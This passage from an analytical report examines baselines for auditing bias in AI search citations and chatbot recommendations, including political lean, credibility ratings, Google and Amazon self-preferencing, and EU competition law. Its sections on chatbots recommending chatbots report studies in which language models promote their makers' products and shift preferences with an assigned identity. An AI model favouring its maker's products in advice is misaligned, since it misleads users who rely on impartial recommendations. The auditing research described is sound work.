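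The Democrats in this panel shared more sites of every kind, an average of 74.9 compared with 54.5 for Republicans. A site that made up the same fraction of both parties' sharing would therefore score −0.16. Relative to that score, CNN leans very slightly to the right.

The table shows how the news citations divide. The paper's text appears to swap the centre figures for Google and Perplexity, since its percentages for the two add up to 102.3% and 97.6%. The table switches them back.

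| Provider | Left-leaning | Centre | Right-leaning | Left-leaning citations per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% | 48 |
| Google | 26.3% | 72.8% | 0.8% | 33 |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 75.2% | 1.2% | 20 |

Yang's charge of liberal bias assumes that left-leaning and right-leaning outlets should get about the same number of citations. All three providers are far from equal, but which one looks most biased depends on the measure. OpenAI's models cite the smallest share of left-leaning outlets, yet they have the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning citations because they hardly ever cite right-leaning outlets.

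Some of the left-leaning citations have little to do with American politics. The scale puts *El País*, *Le Monde*, the Chinese portal Sina and the Russian business site RBC on the left because American Democrats shared them more, but puts *The Guardian* in the centre. Among the 20 outlets that OpenAI's models cite most, the left-leaning ones account for 6.1% of news citations, and foreign outlets make up 3.9 percentage points of that. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) reports a similar pattern for two GPT models with web search, but it uses the same political scores, so it doesn't test whether the scale's zero point is in the right place.

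A better baseline would be the political mix of the articles that could have answered each question. Suppose 60 of 100 suitable articles come from centre outlets, 30 from left-leaning ones and 10 from right-leaning ones. A system that treated the articles equally would cite three left-leaning articles for every right-leaning one, and Perplexity's ratio of 20 would still be far too high. If instead 38 were left-leaning, two were right-leaning and the rest came from centre outlets, a ratio of 19 would be neutral. Yang didn't collect the suitable articles for each question. Most of the questions were about subjects such as technology, sport and entertainment, where the mix of available articles may differ greatly from that in political news. A regression that controls for the question's topic and other factors still gives 18.5% left-leaning and 2.5% right-leaning citations in its reference case,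 but it can't measure which articles were available.

Auditors can also compare the politics of cited sources with those of the population. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) did this in Iceland with a national survey of media use. It found that 57% of the citations it could match went to outlets with right-leaning audiences, and that the cited outlets leaned to the right of the population. AI search therefore doesn't lean left everywhere. The paper treats the result as exploratory because it covers only citations of Icelandic news outlets and reflects the politics of each outlet's audience, not the slant of the cited articles.

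### Audience figures

Comparing each outlet's share of citations with its share of the total news audience would require visit counts for all 1,795 outlets, but published figures for a few are enough to compare pairs. *World's biggest news websites* (Ponsford, 2025) gives *The New York Times* 624.5 million visits in May 2025 and the BBC 474.4 million. For March 2025, Media Confidential's *Top 25 U.S. News Websites* (2025) lists 32.3 million for Axios, 30.4 million for *The Atlantic* and 113.2 million for CNBC. Search Engine Land's *News site traffic is shrinking* gives CNN 323 million and Fox News 249 million in July, shortly after Yang's data end. The ratios below use these figures. An outlet missing from Yang's top 20 can't have a larger share of citations than the last outlet on the list, so the ratio given in those cases is a minimum.

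| Pair | Provider | Ratio of visits | Ratio of citations | Advantage of the first outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC and *The New York Times* | Perplexity | 0.76 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Axios and *The Atlantic* | OpenAI | 1.06 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Axios and CNBC | OpenAI | 0.29 | at least 15 | at least 50 |
| CNN and Fox News | Perplexity | 1.3 | at least 1.8 | at least 1.4 |

*The New York Times* receives 1.7% of Perplexity's news citations, about 24 times an equal share among the 1,430 outlets cited. Relative to its audience, though, it receives fewer citations than the BBC. An outlet can therefore look favoured against an equal-share baseline but disadvantaged compared with a close rival when the baseline is audience.

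Under this baseline, Fox News can argue that it is under-cited relative to CNN, but the size of the gap depends on how audience is measured. *Fox News Digital marks third best month ever* (2025), a company press release, reports 1.94 billion page views for Fox in April 2025 and 1.0 billion for CNN. Using page views instead of visits raises CNN's citation advantage from a factor of at least 1.4 to at least 3.5. Visits also fluctuate. *The Atlantic*'s figure for March was over 40% higher than February's because of one exclusive story. Website visits are also a poor measure of how many people read Reuters and AP, since other outlets republish their reports.

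User satisfaction can't replace these baselines. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, Yang found no significant link between the outlets' political leaning or quality and which answer users preferred.

### Credibility ratings

Yang's third conclusion relies on a quality baseline that counts an outlet as high-quality if it scores above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores come from Lin and colleagues (2023), who combined ratings by the company NewsGuard, the website Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) and several groups of fact-checkers and researchers. By this measure, 96.2% of OpenAI's rated citations went to high-quality outlets, compared with 92.2% of Google's and 89.7% of Perplexity's. About a fifth of all news citations went to outlets with no rating.

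The news site that Google's models cite most is indiatimes.com, the domain of *The Times of India* and *The Economic Times*, which is rated low-quality. It receives 4.3% of citations, more than half of all the low-quality citations from Google's models, so rating this one domain above the cut-off would reduce the low-quality total by more than half. Fox News is just above the cut-off, with 0.53 on what appears to be the same scale in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), compared with 0.84 for NBC and 0.88 for CBS. Raising the cut-off to 0.6 would reclassify Fox as low-quality.

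Lin and colleagues found that the ratings they combined are generally highly correlated, but raters can disagree sharply about a single outlet because they use different criteria. Al Jazeera is classed as high-quality in Yang's data, but *NewsBench* (2026), an expert standard for news answers, flags it as state-controlled, along with Russia's RT and China's Xinhua.

Agreement between raters also doesn't rule out a shared political lean. *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression* (2025) finds that right-leaning content tends to get lower scores from NewsGuard, although scores for every orientation cover the full range. Critics see this as bias in the labels. NewsGuard responds that its criteria are apolitical and concern practices such as correcting errors and disclosing ownership. Both could be partly right. Apolitical criteria would give right-leaning sites lower scores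 if those sites corrected fewer errors, but raters still have to decide what counts as an error. A name-swap test, in which raters score articles without knowing the outlet, could help. If the gap between left and right shrank, that would show the outlets' names had influenced the original scores.

Credibility could explain part of the political imbalance. If 80 of 100 left-leaning outlets and 40 of 100 right-leaning ones passed the credibility cut-off, a system that treated the passing outlets equally would cite two left-leaning outlets for every right-leaning one. That ratio of 2 is far below 20 or 48.

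### Conventional search results

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search engines with the first page of results from Google and Bing in July and August 2025. The AI engines were ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Google's AI Mode and Microsoft's Copilot Search. The 55,936 queries included trending keywords from Google and X, related questions that Google suggested, and 2,281 controversial questions from Quora.

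The AI engines cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, compared with 10.3 on a page of conventional results. Grok cited no pages in 82% of its answers, and Gemini cited none in 38%. Of all the websites, 38% appeared in both kinds of search, 37% only in AI answers and 25% only in conventional results.

AI engines look concentrated when the standard is equal treatment, but slightly less concentrated than conventional search engines. All six AI engines had a lower Gini index than Google and Bing, although the difference from both was statistically significant only for Gemini and Grok. These figures cover websites of every kind, whereas Yang's cover only news. For news, ChatGPT named Reuters and AP more often than the conventional engines did, while Google and Bing gave more space to CNN and *USA Today*. Figures from NewzDash, a vendor of search data, are consistent with this difference. According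 to its *Top 100 News Sites & Publishers in U.S. by Search Visibility* (2025), *The New York Times* was 2.7 times as visible as Reuters in Google's Top Stories in April 2025. OpenAI's models cited Reuters at least 50 times as often as *The New York Times* that spring.

The choice of baseline also changes the conclusion about political leaning. On MBFC's scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), every engine had a mean and a median below zero, including Google and Bing. AI search therefore leans left relative to zero, but so does conventional search. Gemini still stands out because 6.4% of the websites it cited score below −5.

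Zhang and colleagues also report that every AI engine except ChatGPT cites less popular websites than conventional search does, but this holds only in comparison with Google, not Bing. The median traffic rank, where 1 is the most visited site in the world, was 746 for Google's results and 2,412 for Bing's. Perplexity (1,362) and AI Mode (1,809) fall between the two, and only Grok (2,507), Gemini (3,805) and Copilot (3,912) cite less popular sites than both.

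The credibility results depend heavily on Wikipedia's MBFC rating, which is −0.9 on a scale from −10 to +10. Wikipedia accounts for 32% of all rated citations and 41% of Gemini's, which helps to explain why Gemini came last. If MBFC gave Wikipedia a 5, Gemini's average would rise by 2.4 points. Bing came first partly because 28% of its rated results were pages on bing.com, which scores 6.3. Ratings also cover only a minority of sites in such comparisons. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) could match MBFC ratings to only 20.8% of conventional results and 18.7% of the references in Google's AI Overviews.

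Conventional search results are a convenient baseline, but not a neutral one. An auditor can collect them for the same question on the same day, so both systems face roughly the same web. They are also the right baseline for predicting which outlets will lose readers as people switch to AI search. However, Google and Bing rank pages partly by authority and reputation, which helps established sites, and Bing's many links to itself show that a search engine can favour its owner. Earlier audits reviewed by Yang found that Google's news results also came mostly from a few popular outlets and leaned left. AI search isn't independent of conventional search either. Where an AI engine's sources overlapped with conventional results, those sources held first place in the conventional ranking more often than any other position, so a match may only mean that the AI engine inherited that ranking.

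### Outlets that refuse and outlets with a deal

If an outlet blocks AI companies but still appears in conventional search results, comparing the two makes the publisher's decision look like the AI engine's bias. In October and November 2025, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news questions to four AI tools. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) reports that *The Guardian* appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers and 53% of Gemini's. Neither tool cited the BBC, the country's most popular and trusted news outlet. Perplexity used the BBC for 36% of the questions, and Google's AI Overviews used it for 52.5% of the 61 questions that produced an overview.

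The BBC blocks AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) explains that a publisher could opt out of Gemini without affecting its place in Google Search, but could not at that time do the same with AI Overviews. The BBC is therefore missing from Gemini but appears in AI Overviews. Perplexity cites the BBC despite the block. It says it respects such blocks but works with other firms that run their own crawlers. In City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, OpenAI said it respects the choice of publishers like the BBC to stay out.

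An outlet that has chosen to withdraw its articles from an AI system doesn't belong in that system's candidate set, so its expected share is zero under every baseline and its absence isn't disfavour. If the BBC objects to the terms on which AI companies offer to use its work, its complaint is about licensing. Readers still get a narrower answer, whether the publisher or the AI company is responsible.

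Removing an outlet also raises the other outlets' shares. *The Guardian* received 27% of ChatGPT's links to publishers. If the BBC had taken 31%, as it did on Perplexity, and the others had shrunk in proportion, *The Guardian* would have had about 19%. *The Telegraph* appeared in 4% of ChatGPT's answers and *The Sun* in 1%, but an auditor would also have to find out whether ChatGPT could read their articles before calling these low figures disfavour.

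*The Guardian* has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, which may help it in ChatGPT but can't explain its lead in Gemini. Digital Watch's *AI news needs ‘nutrition labels’, UK think tank says* also names the *Financial Times* as a licensed outlet, and that case is more suspicious. The *Financial Times* received 7% of the news citations from OpenAI's models in Yang's data but didn't make the top 20 for Google or Perplexity, where its share was at most about a seventh as large. OpenAI's models therefore favour it by the rival-model baseline.

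That doesn't prove the deal bought a better ranking, because the *Financial Times* has a paywall, and a system without a licence may be unable to read the articles it would otherwise cite. To separate access from preference, an auditor could look only at articles that every system can open and compare the outlet's citations before and after the deal. If the outlet gains citations for these articles too, but not in rival systems, preferential ranking becomes the more likely explanation.

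### Pages written by AI

When reputable outlets block AI crawlers, other pages take their place in AI search answers. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, cite research showing that reputable news sites block these crawlers more often than sites that spread misinformation. They asked four AI search engines 712 questions on politics, health and the environment, then ran the cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text. Pangram could check 19,154 pages and classified about 16% of them as AI-generated.

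The true share is probably higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If all 105 articles were AI-generated and Pangram misses the same proportion elsewhere, the true share is about 23%.

| Engine | Gini index | Share of sources classified as AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.65 | 7.3% |
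| Gemini | 0.60 | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 0.56 | 9.4% |
| Copilot | 0.49 | 27.8% |

Copilot spreads its citations most evenly, so it is the fairest of the four engines under the uniform baseline. It also cites the largest share of AI-generated pages. ChatGPT's citations are the most concentrated, and it cites the smallest share of AI-generated pages. Four engines are too few to establish a trend, but where AI-generated pages appear could explain the pattern. The 25 most cited websites received 23.8% of all citations but supplied only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages, so an engine that cites other websites more often would probably cite more AI-generated pages.

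Treating all sources equally is hard to defend here because AI text costs almost nothing to produce. If a newsroom publishes ten articles on a subject and a content farm publishes 990, treating pages equally would give the farm 99% of the citations. Treating websites equally would help only until the farm registered more websites.

Excluding every AI-generated page would be a mistake too. Some pages that Pangram flagged were on government sites, including the medical archive PubMed Central, and Allaham and Diakopoulos point out that AI-generated text isn't necessarily poor. They didn't check whether the pages were accurate. A quality baseline would include pages based on their accuracy and on whether anyone takes responsibility for their errors, which would also exclude some human-written pages.

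## A company's own products: rival systems and the legal rule of equal treatment

Some companies run systems that answer people's questions and also sell products that those systems could recommend. Google runs both a search engine and an e-mail service, and people ask OpenAI's ChatGPT which chatbot to use. The rival-model baseline, which compares such a system with its competitors, is meant for this situation. Researchers argued about this baseline in a dispute over search engines more than a decade before ChatGPT appeared.

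### Search engines that list their owners' services

The dispute began with Edelman and Lockwood's *Measuring Bias in “Organic” Web Search* (2011). In August 2010 the researchers typed 32 terms into Google, Yahoo, Bing, Ask and AOL. They chose terms for services that search engines commonly offer themselves, such as "email", "calendar" and "maps". About 19% of the results led to pages belonging to one of the five companies. Each engine linked to its owner's services more often than the other engines did, and Google linked to its own more than three times as often as the others did.

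The size of the gap depends on how the auditor expresses it. In his critique *Investigating Search Bias*, Wright (2011) says that Google put its own content first about twice as often as Yahoo and Bing put Google's content first. Part of the difference from Edelman and Lockwood's figure may come from their use of odds ratios. Suppose Google puts its own service first for 50% of terms and its rivals put that service first for 25%. The odds are 1 to 1 at Google and 1 to 3 at the rivals, so the odds ratio is 3, although Google's rate is only twice as high.

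The measured favouritism also depends on how many results the auditor counts. In *Appendix 4*, Edelman and Lockwood repeat the analysis with boxes of images, videos and maps included. For the top result, the odds ratio is 13.5 for Google and 10.0 for Yahoo, with too little data for Bing. For the top three results, it is 14.7 for Bing but only about 1.8 for Google and 1.9 for Yahoo, and the Google and Yahoo ratios are not quite significant at the usual 5% level.

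Edelman and Lockwood also used clicks to check whether the placements served users. On average, the first result received 72% of clicks. But when people searched Google for "email", Gmail came first and received 29%, while Yahoo Mail came second and received 54%. Edelman and Lockwood took this as a sign that Google had put its own interest ahead of its users'. Wright replied that Yahoo can't have been shut out if it got most of the clicks. Both points have some merit, but many people who typed "email" probably wanted to open an account they already had, so their clicks don't necessarily show which service Google should recommend to a newcomer.

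### The same searches with different rivals

In the summer of 2011, Wright ran the same 32 searches on Google, Bing and Blekko, a small independent search engine. The table uses results from Wright's *Extending & Rebutting Edelman & Lockwood on Search Bias* (2011). The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Placement | Own content, no rival agrees | Own content, a rival agrees | Share without agreement |
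|---|---|---|---|
| Google, first result | 21.9% | 21.9% | 50% |
| Bing, first result | 15.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Google, first page | 7.9% | 7.0% | 53% |
| Bing, first page | 13.2% | 3.2% | 80% |

Wright describes all of these as percentages of queries, but 7.9% of 32 isn't close to a whole number, so the first-page figures are probably percentages of results.

He concludes that Bing is consistently more biased than Google. The first-page figures support this on both measures, but for the first result the answer depends on the measure. Google put its own content first without a rival's agreement for seven searches, compared with five for Bing. However, rivals agreed half the time when Google put its own content first, and never when Bing did.

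Wright also objected that Edelman and Lockwood had picked search terms likely to bring up the engines' own services. In *How Much Search Bias Is There?* (2011), he extended the method to a random sample of 1,000 queries from a set that AOL released in 2006, and reported that engines favoured their own content less often in that sample. Edelman argues in his reply, *Revisiting Search Bias at Google*, that such logs are full of odd searches, including one about a dog that urinates on everything. He chose short, popular terms because biased results for those affect many people.

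The two samples measure different things. A random sample shows how common the practice is across all searches. A rival map service cares about searches for maps, where the practice could be common even if it is rare overall.

### Can a rival be a neutral standard?

Wright called Blekko a "control" because it had no reason to link to Google's or Microsoft's pages unless they were useful. Edelman doubted that any good comparison existed. If Google had half the market and five competitors had 10% each, he wrote, an auditor could compare Google with a consensus of the others. In the actual market, Google was followed by Bing and Yahoo, then by firms such as Blekko with far less than 1%. By the time of Wright's test, Bing supplied Yahoo's results, so the two were no longer independent points of comparison.

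Blekko's independence from Google is a good reason to trust its motives, but doesn't show that its results were good. If a weak search engine leaves out Google Maps, the omission may be a mistake. Bing agreed with nearly two thirds of the high positions that Google gave its own content, even though Microsoft competed with Google. A rival that recommends a competitor's product acts against its own interest, so Bing's agreement is stronger evidence than Blekko's results.

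Wright objected more broadly that search engines are supposed to differ. They use different methods, and people who choose Google may like Google's other services, so some of the gap could reflect what each engine's users want. He also argued that a gap doesn't prove harm to consumers. Edelman replied that the same conduct can have different effects depending on who does it. Microsoft faced antitrust litigation for including its browser in Windows, while Apple could include Safari in its own system because it lacked Microsoft's market power. Later court rulings partly supported each of them on this point.

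### Chatbots that recommend chatbots

Parikh applied the same design to language models. Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of answers, compared with 15% for other companies' models. He found no similar gap for the companies' other products. Google's models recommended Google Search and the Chrome browser less often than other companies' models did. A comparison with rivals would therefore show no promotion of Google Search, and would even suggest that Google's models disfavour it. Gemini's frequent use of Google services in code is not clear evidence of self-promotion either, since Meta's Llama also favoured them.

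Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, used product quality as the baseline instead of rival systems. They asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank the companies' products for tasks such as coding, mathematics and scientific reasoning, then compared the rankings with benchmark scores. On average, models ranked their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the scores justified, and the effect was largest for OpenAI's models.

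A product that moves up one place in every fifth ranking gains an average of 0.2 positions. That is a small advantage next to the 77-point gap for Claude, but the two figures measure different things. If a model already ranks its maker's product second, the product can gain only one place, but that can change every recommendation when the user wants a single name. Rankings can also legitimately differ from benchmarks, which may not cover price, speed or the user's kind of work. The advantage of benchmarks is that they don't depend on what competitors' models recommend.

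### Telling a model who made it

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, kept the model the same and changed what it was told about its identity. Their 72 experiments used about 41,000 queries and eight models. In the basic task, the model receives two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, and writes one of the names after each word. It scores 100% if it always pairs its own name with the pleasant words and the rival's with the unpleasant ones. A score of 50% means no preference.

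On the public ChatGPT website, GPT-4o scored 90% against Claude and 98% against Gemini. The preference vanished when the researchers used the API, through which software sends questions to a model directly. They suspected that the website's hidden instructions, which reportedly begin by stating that the model is ChatGPT, caused the difference. They therefore added a line to the API instructions that gave the model either its real identity or a rival's.

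| Preference measured | No identity given | Real identity given | Rival's identity given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: GPT over Gemini | 53% | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o: GPT over Claude | 51% | 91% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over GPT | not in this test | 99% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over Claude | not in this test | 90% | 12% |

GPT-4o almost completely reversed its choices when the instructions called it Gemini or Claude. The preference extended to the companies too, with GPT-4o favouring OpenAI over Google in 98% of word pairings under its real identity and 10% under Gemini's. The same thing happened with an invented model called Kingo, which the models can't have learned about in training.

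Pairing words is very different from giving advice, so the researchers also asked the models to rate job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot. One candidate, for example, had praised one language model and dismissed another. In 20 of 24 tests, the model gave significantly higher ratings to the option that matched its assigned identity. The differences were usually less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Telling the models to be neutral and unbiased barely changed the pattern.

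The medical chatbot example shows why this design is useful. When the instructions identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated the safety of a GPT-powered chatbot 0.15 points higher than that of a Gemini-powered one. When they identified it as Gemini, it rated the GPT-powered chatbot 0.55 points lower. These differences average to a 0.2-point preference for the Gemini-powered chatbot, and each assigned identity shifted the result 0.35 points from that average toward the matching chatbot. An auditor who tested only the real identity would have reported a 0.15-point preference for the GPT-powered chatbot and missed most of the effect of identity.

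The baseline here is the same model with a different identity, so rival companies' preferences don't affect it. In this name-swap test, the auditor changes the adviser's name but not the products. The test can't detect a preference from training that stays the same whatever the instructions say. If GPT-4o had favoured OpenAI by ten points under both identities, the difference between them would have been zero.

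An informal experiment suggests that such preferences exist. In *LLMs Play Favorites*, Pinkowish had four newer models choose a supplier for a fictional company. The proposals from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Z.ai were identical except for the name, and he rotated their order. Both OpenAI models chose OpenAI unusually often, even when he hadn't told them which company made them. This is one person's blog post about one invented company, so the experiment needs repeating, but it used more than 5,000 runs, and the identical terms rule out differences between the offers as an explanation.

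A complaint about what consumers see needs evidence from the product that consumers use. Many studies use an API instead because it is easier to automate, but researchers using one would have missed GPT-4o's preference for itself in these experiments. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same shopping questions to ChatGPT's website and its API moments apart, only 12% of the web domains displayed as sources appeared in both.

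### What a gap of 15 points can mean

In an invented example, a company's model names that company's product in 60% of answers, and two rivals' models name it in 40% and 50%. The rivals' average is 45%, so the company's model is 15 points above the rival-model baseline. If each figure comes from 100 independent answers, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 3 to 27 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Collecting more answers would not solve two remaining problems.

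One weakness of using rival models as the baseline is that it misses any bias all three models share. Suppose independent tests suggest that the product deserves only 25% of the recommendations, but all three models overrate it because it is famous. The company's model is 35 points above that quality baseline, and its rivals are 20 points above it on average. Comparing the company's model with its rivals shows only the 15-point difference between them, not the 20 points by which the rivals also overrate the product.

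*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a possible bias of this kind. Researchers asked 11 models general questions about the five best or most promising options. AI appeared in roughly three quarters of the lists and, when it did, nearly always came first. If the models all recommend AI about equally often, comparing them with each other will show nothing unusual, even though all their makers stand to gain. The high rate doesn't prove bias, because the experiment had no standard for how often AI should appear and the wording of the questions encouraged fashionable answers. A separate test on salaries did have a standard, and in it the models overestimated pay for AI jobs by 7.5 percentage points more than pay for matched jobs outside AI.

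The other problem is that the rivals may favour their own products. Suppose that without self-promotion the two rivals would name the first company's product in 50% and 60% of answers. Each shifts ten percentage points from that product to its own, which produces the observed 40% and 50%.

| | First company's model | Rivals' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals without self-promotion | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
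| Rivals with self-promotion | 60% | 45% | 15 points |

The first company's model gives the same answers in both rows, but its apparent favouritism triples. If the auditor repeats the calculation for each rival's product, the first company's self-promotion will enlarge those gaps too. Parikh's 15% for Claude has this weakness, because OpenAI's and Google's models may name their own assistants in answers that would otherwise have named Claude. But correcting for this is unlikely to close the 77-point gap.

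One remedy is to use models from companies that don't sell the product, as Wright did with Blekko. In the example, two such models might name the product in 54% and 56% of answers, which would restore the gap of 5 points. But a commercially independent model can still have learned from a competitor. Parikh studied Tulu 3, an open model whose developers had GPT-4o judge which training answers were better. During that stage of training, Tulu's choices moved 8 points towards the brands GPT-4o recommends (90% interval 2 to 14). He found no clear shift of this kind in two other open models, for which half the training pairs came from several judges and the other half involved no judge. An auditor looking for a neutral model should therefore check who judged its training data as well as what its maker sells.

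### Amazon's brands and similar products

A company's own products can also be compared with similar products in the same system, without needing a rival system. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) did this in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*. They recruited shoppers to install a browser extension that recorded the products in their Amazon search results, along with each product's position and characteristics. Amazon's own brands, such as Amazon Basics, ranked higher than other products with similar observed characteristics. This advantage was 30 to 60% as large as that of sponsored products.

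Amazon's brands appear to get much of the benefit of a sponsored position because Amazon owns them, whereas other brands have to pay for it.

The main objection is that two products can look alike in the researchers' data but differ in ways that Amazon can see. Suppose two packs of batteries have the same price and rating, but customers return 2% of Amazon's and 6% of the other brand's. A ranking that penalised returns would put Amazon's batteries higher even if brand ownership played no part in it. The browser extension can't collect return rates, so the researchers would attribute the higher ranking to Amazon's ownership.

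An outcome test, like the one used in lending, could help to separate the two explanations by comparing purchases. If Amazon ranked products purely by how likely shoppers are to buy them, its own brands should sell about as well as other products that only just earned the same position. Lower sales would suggest that Amazon had ranked its brands higher than that standard justified.

Quality that an auditor can't observe makes favouritism look larger than it is, but controlling for reviews can make it look smaller. A product shown in good positions for years gets more buyers and therefore more reviews. If an auditor compares Amazon's batteries only with brands that have as many reviews, they count part of the advantage from past favouritism as merit. The estimate could be wrong in either direction, and more data on what shoppers see wouldn't show which.

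### What the Google Shopping case decided

In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. Google displayed the service prominently at or near the top of the results. It also used algorithms that demoted competing comparison sites, but didn't apply them to its own service. The Commission found that even the highest-ranked competitor appeared, on average, only on the fourth page. It required Google to use the same processes and methods to position and display competing services as it used for its own.

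An equal-treatment rule requires the same criteria for every product but sets no target for any product's share of results. For example, a search engine might rank hotel-booking sites by price alone. If its owner's site has 20% of the market but comes first in 70% of searches because it is usually the cheapest, a market-share baseline would show strong favouritism, even though the engine ranks every site the same way. The engine could also lower the ranking of slow pages on every site except its owner's. That would break the rule even if the owner's site came first in only 10% of searches, which is below its market share.

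The Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed Google's final appeal in September 2024. It also said that a dominant company doesn't automatically break competition law by treating its own products better than its rivals'. That depends on the circumstances, which in this case included Google's dominance in general search and the comparison sites' dependence on its traffic. The ruling is therefore partly consistent with both Wright's view that favouring one's own service isn't unlawful in itself and Edelman's view that a dominant company may have to refrain from something a small one can do.

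Article 6(5) of the EU's Digital Markets Act forbids "gatekeepers" to treat their own services and products more favourably than similar ones from other companies "in ranking and related indexing and crawling". Gatekeepers are large companies that the European Commission has designated for particular services, such as Google for its search engine and Amazon for its marketplace. The Commission doesn't have to prove dominance or harm in each case, but it still has to decide which products are similar, so the difficulty with Amazon's batteries remains.

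The rule is harder to apply to a language model than to a conventional ranking. An investigator can search a ranking program for a line that exempts the owner's site, but a model's preferences are spread over billions of numbers, none of which can be read as a criterion by itself. The investigator can instead run a name-swap test with the owner's name and a competitor's. Even if the results are equal, the model's criteria could still suit the owner. For instance, if a model favours calendars that work well with Gmail, it applies the same criterion to every calendar, but Google's has an advantage.

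### Which rules reach chatbots

The Digital Markets Act defines ranking broadly enough to include virtual assistants and answers that present a single result. A chatbot's recommendation can therefore count as a ranking, but Article 6(5) applies only if the chatbot belongs to a service for which the Commission has designated a gatekeeper. AI answers inside Google's search results are clearly connected to a designated service. A separate chatbot, such as ChatGPT, needs its own designation.

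On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report. OpenAI must therefore submit to independent audits, give researchers access to data, and assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to consumers who shop online. These duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company, so around the end of December 2026 if it did so on the day of the designation.

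None of these duties requires ChatGPT to treat OpenAI's products and its competitors' equally. If ChatGPT recommended itself in 90% of answers about chatbots, OpenAI might have to examine whether this misleads consumers, but a competitor couldn't use the Digital Services Act to demand a particular position in ChatGPT's answers. The access to data may matter more in practice, because researchers with access to internal records could check for instructions or ranking rules that favour the owner, while most of the audits described so far had to infer preferences from answers alone.

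Paid placement raises a separate legal question because the product usually belongs to an advertiser, not the company that runs the chatbot. According to *Incumbent Advantage*, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. In August it extended them to 31 European markets. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that advertisements there are most likely to appear when people ask for product recommendations. They cite research that found advertisements in 10 to 14% of such sessions.

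A ban on favouring one's own products mostly doesn't apply when another company, such as a shoe maker, pays for space. The more relevant rule is in the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which bans search results that don't clearly disclose advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. This rule applies to traders in general, not only gatekeepers. Because it predates today's chatbots, a company might argue that a conversational answer isn't a search result, though ChatGPT's designation as a search engine weakens that argument. The Digital Services Act also requires very large search engines to keep a public archive of their advertisements, including who paid for them.

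These rules require disclosure and leave the advertiser free to buy attention. A labelled advertisement below an answer can be lawful even if the product is mediocre. Advertising's influence is harder to detect when it changes the answer itself, which carries no label. An auditor can again use rival chatbots, this time to compare changes in a brand's share of recommendations rather than the share itself. Suppose a brand's share of ChatGPT's unlabelled recommendations rises from 20% to 28% after it starts advertising there, while its share in chatbots where it doesn't advertise rises from 30% to 35%. The brand gained 5 points in those chatbots without advertising, perhaps because of good reviews, so only the other 3 points of its gain in ChatGPT need an explanation. The rivals' long-standing preference for the brand doesn't distort this comparison, as long as that preference stayed the same.
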